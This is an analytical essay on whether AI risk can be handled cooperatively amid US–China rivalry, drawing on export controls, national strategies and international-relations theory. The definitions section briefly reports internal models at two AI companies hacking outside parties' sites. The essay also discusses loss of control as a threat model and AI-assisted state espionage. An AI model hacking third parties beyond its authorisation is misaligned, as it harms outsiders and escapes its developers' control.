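# Whether AI Risk Can Be Separated from US–China Competition over AI

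## What would it mean to separate AI risk from US–China rivalry?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats AI as a main field of competition with the other. Many AI researchers, and some officials in both countries, also think AI could cause disasters that cross borders. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a channel for talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). How much such talks can achieve depends on separability, the possibility of handling AI's dangers by agreement while the two countries remain rivals, including over AI.

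The concession argument against separating AI risk from US–China rivalry is that AI is so central to national power that any limit on it gives something away to the rival. The shared-danger argument for separating them is that an AI disaster would hurt both countries, so both have reason to prevent it together.

### Basic terms

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' and users' intentions in ways people cannot correct. In a mild case, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside parties' sites. Both companies paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). People could still intervene in this case, but the worry is that they could not do so with later systems.

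Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, as a terrorist group would if it designed a pathogen with a model's help. States misuse AI too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites this case against Beijing's proposals for AI governance. The American and Chinese governments would both want to stop the terrorists, but the espionage was part of their rivalry, so it hardly counts as a shared danger.

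Restraint is any limit a state accepts on developing, deploying or using AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a small restraint on the use of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean an American decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy.

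The capability balance is how the two countries' AI capabilities compare and how fast the gap is changing. In May 2026, Axios reported a US Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, former White House official McGuire estimates that much tighter US controls on chip exports could extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months.

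### The concession argument

In steps, the argument runs:

1. AI underlies military and economic power.
2. A state that accepts restraint has less AI power than it would otherwise have had.
3. Rivals judge a deal by what it does to their power relative to each other.
4. So any restraint is a concession to the rival.

Leaders often talk as if the opening premise were obvious. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026. The premise about relative power ("relative gains" to international relations scholars) also fits accounts from people close to the diplomacy. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2026) reports in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that any cooperative proposal must first pass a political test: "Does it advantage the other side?"

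Restraint looks most like a concession when one country stops alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leader with a six-month head start that halts while its rival keeps going. The follower takes twelve months to catch up, longer than the head start would suggest, because about 81 percent of its progress initially comes from knowledge spreading from the leader, and this source dries up as the gap closes. The inputs are illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that the leader gains some time and then loses the lead.

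Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would not keep to a limit on both countries, though such a limit looks fairer because it could in principle leave the gap between them unchanged. They expect the law to make American companies obey a treaty and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not. They add that China trails in foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They also argue that inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to deny China the inputs to AI and to develop its own AI as fast as it can.

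Beijing has the opposite suspicion. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, has warned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back China's technology. A single measure cannot shift the capability balance towards both countries at once, so the two camps probably have different measures in mind. A slowdown at the frontier would set the leader back most, while limits on chips or freely downloadable models would mainly constrain China.

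So the effect depends on the measure, which weakens an argument whose conclusion depends on the word "any". Some measures may not reduce capability at all. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks took no warheads away from either side, and their purpose, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), was to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, imagines an AI technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

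Domestic rules are another test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians routinely invoke the race with China to argue for light regulation at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, has argued that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it and spare developers European-style rules. According to Sheehan, however, China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, and they did not dramatically slow its innovation. Patell and Guest also object to the word "concession", because a state may limit itself in its own interest. The United States, for instance, at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its capacity to win a nuclear war.

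These cases show that "any" is too strong, but much of the claim still holds. Brundage and Werner (2025), who favour cooperation, concede in *America First Meets Safety First* that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined". The Center for American Progress argues that the work of controlling AI needs time most of all. Gaining that time means slowing development, a form of restraint that does reduce capability.

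### The shared-danger argument

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Loss of control and misuse would hurt both countries.
2. Neither country can prevent them alone.
3. So both gain from joint action, whatever else divides them.

The claim that neither country can manage AI risk alone rests on how easily the harm crosses borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic damage anywhere, so even perfect safety at home leaves a country exposed to the other's mistakes. Working together on this risk does not require goodwill. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably sees an American laboratory, rushing out a model under pressure from investors, as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI. Nationwide chaos from such an AI could threaten the party's rule, which would be reason enough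 for the party to want to know what the Americans are doing about the risk.

The steps leave out what governments believe. For the two countries to act on their common interest, both governments have to perceive the danger and rank it above losing ground to the other. McGuire accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, and that dealing with such risks will eventually take cooperation. But McGuire thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about non-state actors with dangerous models. If so, the two countries share a danger but don't give it the same priority. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

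Even a government with the right priorities may refuse to pause if it expects the other to race. On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on these grounds: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The same problem appears in Gan's model, where both countries do better under a mutual pause than in a race, but each is tempted to advance in secret, and a race remains a stable outcome.

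The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Brundage and Werner think the United States and China share an interest in the survival of the human race, but that their interests diverge over the wide middle range of outcomes, where AI redistributes power without destroying anyone. A government that thinks extinction very unlikely will spend most of its attention on those outcomes.

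One person can make both arguments. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended export controls as a way to "maintain as large a lead as possible" over China, as quoted in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan writes that diplomacy is essential precisely because the competition is so intense.

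### Why smallpox and climate are different

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to eradicate smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*, and in the late 1950s its delegation proposed a worldwide eradication programme to the World Health Assembly. Little happened until 1967, when an intensified campaign began with American support and an American director, D. A. Henderson, as *Smallpox Eradication* recounts. Neither government had to give up missiles, factories, research or any other main source of power to take part, whereas a limit on AI would restrict the technology that the United States and China are competing to have.

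Ken Alibek, a Soviet official who defected to the United States, said that a Soviet weapons programme produced tons of weaponised smallpox virus, a claim repeated in a review of antiviral drugs, *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak*. If Alibek is right, a state can help to remove a danger from the world while preparing to inflict it on an enemy. That gives some support to separability, since the public health work went ahead regardless. But the eradication campaign never required the Soviet Union to give up the weapon. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons did, which makes it a closer parallel to AI restraint, and the Soviet Union broke it after signing.

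Climate change is a closer comparison to AI. Cutting emissions raises costs, so a country that cuts them can lose industry to a rival that does not. But countries want energy and output rather than the emissions themselves, and they can increasingly get both by cleaner means. Nearly all of them have made pledges under the Paris Agreement. With AI, what countries want and what creates the risk are largely the same thing, a more capable model. Rivalry has disrupted cooperation even on climate. China broke off talks with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that American diplomats complain that China habitually uses dialogue for political gain.

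### Three claims about cooperation

People who call AI risk inseparable from the rivalry may mean that no cooperation on AI is possible without détente, a general easing of tension like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this when they cite the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible. Xiao describes a similar view in China, where diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperating at all, while Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency can build it. Taken literally, the claim is false, because the two presidents made their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons when relations were very poor. McGuire answers that nuclear command is "likely a class of one", because there is no other military capability where both would willingly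 forgo the advantages of AI. That may be so, but it defends a weaker claim, since it allows for an exception.

The weaker claim is that only minor cooperation is possible under present politics. Sheehan, who thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and methods of testing models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, likewise want a standing exchange among technical experts in which neither side gives anything up in return for the other's action. Sheehan acknowledges that such modest steps may not be enough. McGuire thinks a serious agreement could come later without détente, once the US is so far ahead that Beijing wants limits on American AI.

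Others hold that substantial restraint is possible while the rivalry goes on. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development, and says that they need only grasp the severity of the risk, not trust each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in capping the size of AI training runs and limiting dangerous research, with verification (checks by each party that the other is complying) in place of trust. In the main example of Gan's model, a mutual pause remains worth its monitoring costs for almost nineteen months. Halving those costs extends the pause to nearly thirty-two months, while doubling them makes it unviable even at the start. Claims of this kind therefore depend on what verification can do, and they assume that the two countries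 are still talking. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that in an open war, even leaders who had both come to see AI as a threat to human existence would find it extraordinarily difficult to rebuild the communication channels they needed.

A substantial agreement could also leave AI risk tied to the rivalry. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests Washington consider loosening its chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. Such a deal would make safety one more thing the two rivals bargain over. Sheehan rejects it, arguing that a government that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession to another country will not do the work well.

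## How central is AI to American and Chinese power?

The premise that AI underlies military and economic power is partly about how governments treat AI and partly about the technology itself. National strategies and export rules are good evidence of whether Washington and Beijing treat AI as central. It is harder to judge whether AI really determines how powerful a country is, because most of the expected effects have yet to arrive.

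### National strategies

In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump writes that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power", and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said that the United States had to win in AI to remain "the leading economic and military power" (Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck, which matters for the argument about diffusion below.

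The Pentagon followed in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, signed a memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In it, the Department of War (2026) forecasts that AI will redefine military affairs "over the next decade". Hegseth ordered seven fast-track projects. He also required that the military receive the newest commercial models within thirty days of their public release, which Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, calls a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement".

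China's main civilian AI policy, the "AI+" plan, aims to spread the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025, with targets of more than 70 percent take-up of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Two months later the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). They call for carrying out "AI+" across the board and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. They also call for "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in six fields, including chips, machine tools and biomanufacturing.

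Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into mechanised, "informatised" and "intelligentised" stages. Networks and precision weapons decide battles in the informatised stage, while in the intelligentised stage AI also speeds up command decisions and directs large numbers of unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described this last stage as "on the horizon", and in his report to the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

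AI is near the top of both countries' priorities, but I would not put it there alone based on these documents. The US National Security Strategy of December 2025 names AI alongside biotechnology and quantum computing, and the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's first economic task for 2026–2030 is a modern industrial base built on manufacturing. It is also unclear what either side wants to win. A summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a zero-sum mood in both capitals but says no government has a clear vision of what "winning" looks like.

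### American controls on chips

Export controls are better evidence of AI's importance than strategies are, because imposing them means giving something up. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run large models. Chinese companies responded partly by renting such chips in other countries. In May 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security stated that chips for China-based companies need a licence even outside China (BIS, 2026). The companies could still use chips that somebody else owned.

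A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo.
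- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Data centres that work together as one system count together.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

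The threshold is low. Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer the company's best chip, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

Yet ten months earlier the same bureau had made the H200 itself easier to sell to China. From January 15, 2026, it reviewed licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The conditions are strict. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the exported processing power may not exceed half of what the seller's American customers receive, that no chips may go to military users, and that sellers must describe how the buyer will prevent remote access by such users.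 When Trump announced the change in December 2025, he also said the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds.

The H200 policy looks like an attempt to keep a lead over China while earning money from it. An administration that regarded every addition to China's compute as an intolerable loss of power would not have adopted it. The policy therefore suggests a weaker view of AI's centrality than the one in the strategies. American policy on the models themselves has been unsteady too. In June 2026, a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) listed a Commerce Department ban on foreign use of two AI models. Two weeks later, the centre's bulletin listed the department's withdrawal of an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. The November rule also scrapped an unenforced Biden-era category for controlling exports of model weights, the numbers that a model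 learns in training.

### What Chinese laboratories expect to lose

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in November 2026 but missed that date. One source thought the new rule could delay the release into 2027.

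Z.AI's delay is also partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese developers have relied on this method. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation weakens chip controls, because copying abilities takes less computing power than discovering them. Losing access to both chips and distillation is therefore worse for Chinese developers than losing either alone. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the companies as squeezed by both the US government and their American competitors.

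These forecasts come from unnamed insiders and were made within days of the rule. Moonshot's also assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule leaves room for licences and small-scale rental. Z.AI has also found a way to partly offset the restrictions. In November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets the model match others about three to four times that size. Even so, access to American chips clearly seems to affect how fast Chinese laboratories can move, though this doesn't establish how much Chinese power depends on their speed.

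### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, in a draft that also covers solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. Other advanced technology would need a licence.

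According to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, a large model would fall under the licensing rules if it met any one of several tests, such as using at least 10^26 operations in training, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft also covers design know-how for AI chips made at 14 nanometres or below.

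The exemptions remove much of the controls' effect. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover anything already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In Rong's analysis of the leading models, the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, even though both models exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks in the top ten but is also exempt because it is open. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is large and closed, so the rules would cover it.

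The draft mainly prevents foreigners from acquiring the underlying technology. Rong traces this to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Chinese laboratories therefore stand to lose little of their foreign business, but they stand to lose some freedom to sell themselves or relocate, and perhaps to run closed models on third-party servers abroad. In the first week of an interim registration scheme, DeepSeek and MiniMax obtained clearance for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to a state-linked account quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

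The commerce ministry also gave safety reasons, saying it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control". The proposed bans include technology for generating malicious code with AI. One measure can evidently serve both rivalry and safety, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which motive is behind it. Both governments now accept costs to their own companies to keep AI technology from each other.

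### What AI adds to the economy

The American private sector spends far more on AI than China's does. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned about half a trillion dollars of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres. Some of the money is borrowed, including $30 billion that Meta raised by selling bonds in October 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, a comparison that leaves out most Chinese state funding.

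Building data centres adds less to US GDP than these sums suggest, because much of the money goes on imported equipment, which counts towards other countries' output. The spending is also a poor guide to what the computers will eventually do, which is the reason to build data centres.

Forecasts of AI's eventual economic gain differ widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. A year earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs had thought it could raise global GDP by 7 percent over a similar period. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is still large, and it is too early to say that AI determines which economy is stronger.

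### Military uses, present and expected

Armed forces already use AI, mostly to handle information. In February 2024 a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. AFCEA, a defence technology association, lists Hegseth's seven projects by name. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots and is largely an office tool. Others, such as Swarm Forge and Agent Network, are for forces that the Pentagon wants to have. Swarm Forge is to develop new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network is to use AI agents in planning and battle management. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the memorandum sets out to make the military "AI-first" through these projects, which implies that the military was not AI-first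 already. *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, by Annett and Giordano, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department has historically under-deployed AI.

The best public evidence on China is older. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the money went to autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, and predicting when equipment would need repair. This was a serious effort, but it took a small share of a defence budget of around $200 billion and fell far short of the "intelligentised" warfare described in Chinese military theory. Spending has very probably grown since.

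Cyber operations are the main exception to this gradual adoption. A state has already used a frontier model against foreign targets, in the Chinese espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. An attacker can use such a model without building a new factory or fleet, so a lead of a few months could matter immediately.

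### Ding's diffusion argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the main reason to doubt that leading at the frontier of AI determines national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity only when very many industries adopt them, which takes decades. The country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most, contrary to the common view that a country rises by inventing the key technology first and dominating the new industry around it.

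Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine-based manufacturing, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computing spread more widely in the United States and universities there trained people to use it.

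Electricity shows why the process is slow. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

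If AI follows this pattern, a limit on frontier models would reduce a country's power less than the concession argument suggests. If both countries stopped training more capable models for two years, their hospitals, factories and ministries could spend that time learning to use the models they already had. On Ding's account, most of the economic gain comes from this kind of adoption. China's "AI+" targets fit this view, as do the Action Plan's passages on slow adoption. Even Hegseth's memorandum, as quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, describes the American lead as one in "integrating this technology".

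How much a limit on AI would weaken a country depends on what the limit covers. A cap on total computing power would slow adoption, because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, and on Ding's theory slower adoption could greatly reduce a country's power. A cap on only the largest training runs would not slow adoption in this way. However, Ding's theory rests on just three industrial revolutions, and it explains economic leadership over decades, whereas a defence minister may worry about a war next year.

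### Could AI that does research break the pattern?

Electricity spread slowly because people had to work out how to use it. AI that could do scientific and engineering research might do much of the work of figuring out how to use AI. It could also help build its successor. The leader's models would then produce still better ones, and a head start of a few months could grow instead of fading. In that case, invention and diffusion would no longer be separate stages, and a pause at the frontier might set the leader back far more than Ding's history implies.

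There are two main reasons to expect less than this. First, research has steps that faster thinking does not remove, such as running experiments, making chips and testing drugs on patients. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that when such steps are essential, they can hold back growth however well machines do everything else. Second, knowledge leaks to followers, as Gan's model of a pause assumes. Distillation is one route. A lasting lead is still possible, because a leader that kept its best models for internal use would leak less, and one with more chips could run more experiments.

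The possibility of AI that improves itself with little human help also complicates the case against restraint. A lead in frontier AI would be most valuable if such AI were developed, but it is also one of the most likely routes to loss of control. A government that expects it therefore has the strongest reason both to fear falling behind and to want a limit that binds both sides.

On present evidence, both governments treat AI as central to their power, and access to chips affects how quickly Chinese laboratories advance. AI is also already used in espionage and military intelligence. Claims that it will transform productivity or decide wars, or that a short lead in research will compound, are still predictions. Those predictions must be right for the concession argument to show that a limit on frontier AI would deprive a country of much of its power, but leaders who believe them may refuse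 the limit even if the predictions are wrong.

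## When does concern about relative power block an agreement?

The concession argument assumes that rivals judge a deal by how it changes their relative power. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about when this concern prevents an agreement. Their work suggests that it blocks only some deals, even between bitter rivals. Later research adds that two rivals who both want a limit may still fail to agree on one because they have no safe way to check compliance.

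### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) is the classic statement of the problem, written in reply to liberal scholars who were more hopeful about cooperation. Grieco was writing as a realist, and realists explain world politics by the absence of any authority above states. With no such authority to protect it, a state has to worry that a partner that gains more today will be a stronger enemy later. Grieco wrote that a state's fundamental goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities".

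Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value of a deal to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between those gains. The state accepts the deal if U is positive. If k were zero, the state would care only about its own gain.

Suppose the state's gain, V, is 10 and its partner's gain, W, is 14. If the state gives the gap of 4 a weight of k, the deal's value to it is U = 10 − 4k. If k is 1, the deal is worth 6 and the state accepts it. If k is 3, the deal is worth −2, and the state turns down a gain of 10 because its partner would gain more. The state breaks even when k is 2.5. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the gains. It is 10 if the partner gains 10 percent more than the state, and 1 if the partner gains twice as much.

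An equal gain is acceptable at any k, because the gap is zero and U equals V. The parties can therefore sometimes make an unequal deal acceptable by evening out the gains. If the partner in the example hands over 2 of its 14, both end up with 12 and the objection disappears. Money and trade concessions are easy to hand over. A lead in AI is harder to divide, although the suggestion that Washington loosen its chip controls in return for a safety pact is an attempt at such compensation.

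By the same formula, a state might accept a loss if its rival loses more. If a ban on chip sales means the seller loses 2 and the buyer loses 6, then U = −2 + 4k, which is positive when k exceeds 0.5. Even a fairly mild concern with relative power can justify giving up sales to do a rival greater harm, which is roughly the reasoning behind American chip controls.

Grieco expected k to vary but never to reach zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher when the partner is a longtime adversary, when the issue is security rather than prosperity, when the state's relative power is declining, and when gains turn easily into military or political strength. Most of these conditions fit the United States and China over AI, so k is probably high on both sides. Because nobody can measure k, the formula is better for comparing deals than for predicting whether a government will sign one.

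The Baruch Plan is an early example of concern about relative power blocking an agreement. The United States presented the plan in 1946, and it would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Avoiding a nuclear arms race would have benefited both countries, but the Americans already knew how to build the bomb and the Soviets did not.

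Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula allows more agreements than his prose, in which states refuse deals that favour their partners. If a state gains 25 (V), its partner gains 60 (W) and k is 0.7, U is 0.5, so the state should accept even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state may hate that an ally will profit more from an alliance but join anyway, because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The threat of an AI disaster could have the same effect. If the disaster would hurt both countries equally, avoiding it adds the same amount to V and W, which makes the deal harder to refuse without changing the gap between them.

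### Two states or many

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) narrowed Grieco's argument. Concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows.

Adding a third state to the example shows why. This state takes no part in the deal and gains nothing, and the first state now compares itself with the average of the other two. That average is 7, so the first state's gain of 10 puts it ahead, and the deal passes at any k. If the first state refuses, the other two may also make a deal without it.

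AI is close to the hard case because the United States and China build the most capable systems and each compares itself mainly with the other. If Washington gave China 90 percent of the weight in its comparison and a third state 10 percent, the threshold in the example would rise only from 2.5 to about 3.8. If more countries had frontier models, concern about relative power would weaken further, but accidents could happen in more places and any limit would have to include more governments.

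Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides do better if they both cooperate than if they both compete, but each does better still by cheating while the other cooperates, as in Gan's model of a mutual pause. Suppose each country gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0.

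The pause is an equal deal, so it is worth 3 to each country at any k, but the value of cheating grows with k. When k is 1, racing alone is worth 10 instead of 5, because the cheating country also values having pulled ahead. If the countries face this choice repeatedly, and any cheating ends the pause for good, the pause lasts only if each country cares enough about the future. Each must value the next round at least 50 percent as much as the present one when k is 0, and at least 78 percent as much when k is 1. Concern about relative power therefore makes even an equal agreement more fragile and more dependent on verification.

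An emergency telephone line between the two governments avoids this problem. If one country refuses to answer, neither can use the line, so the country that cheats gains little, however high k is.

### Whether gains can turn into force

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explained why states would care about a gap in gains. The states in Powell's model want only to do well for themselves. They first decide whether to cooperate, and afterwards each can attack the other, with better prospects if it gained more. When the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make an attack a real option, cooperation collapses because the state that gains less may later be defeated. When those losses are too high, an unequal gain is no threat and the states can cooperate.

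On this view, k depends on what a rival could do with its gains. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which would make war between them enormously destructive. Many gaps in AI, such as whose hospitals or factories adopt it faster, should therefore matter less. Cyber operations are different because states already carry them out in peacetime, as the Chinese espionage campaign with Claude Code showed. Powell's reassurance would also fail if AI let one country disable the other's nuclear forces, and restraint looks far more dangerous to governments that believe this could happen. The same two governments may therefore care little about relative gains in one use of AI and a great deal about them in another.

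### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Governments that want a limit still have to check that the other side is keeping to it. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology largely determine how hard checking is.

The first property is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same production process, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart.

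The other property is integration, which means how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a technology with only a few uses reveals little else about the country, but inspecting a widely used one can reveal weaknesses in other weapons and the trade secrets of whole industries.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies. Some of these changed so much over time that they count more than once, which gives 29 cases in all. The main results look like this:

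| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various means of verification | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

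Rockets show how a technology can move between these categories. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell the two apart from a distance, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

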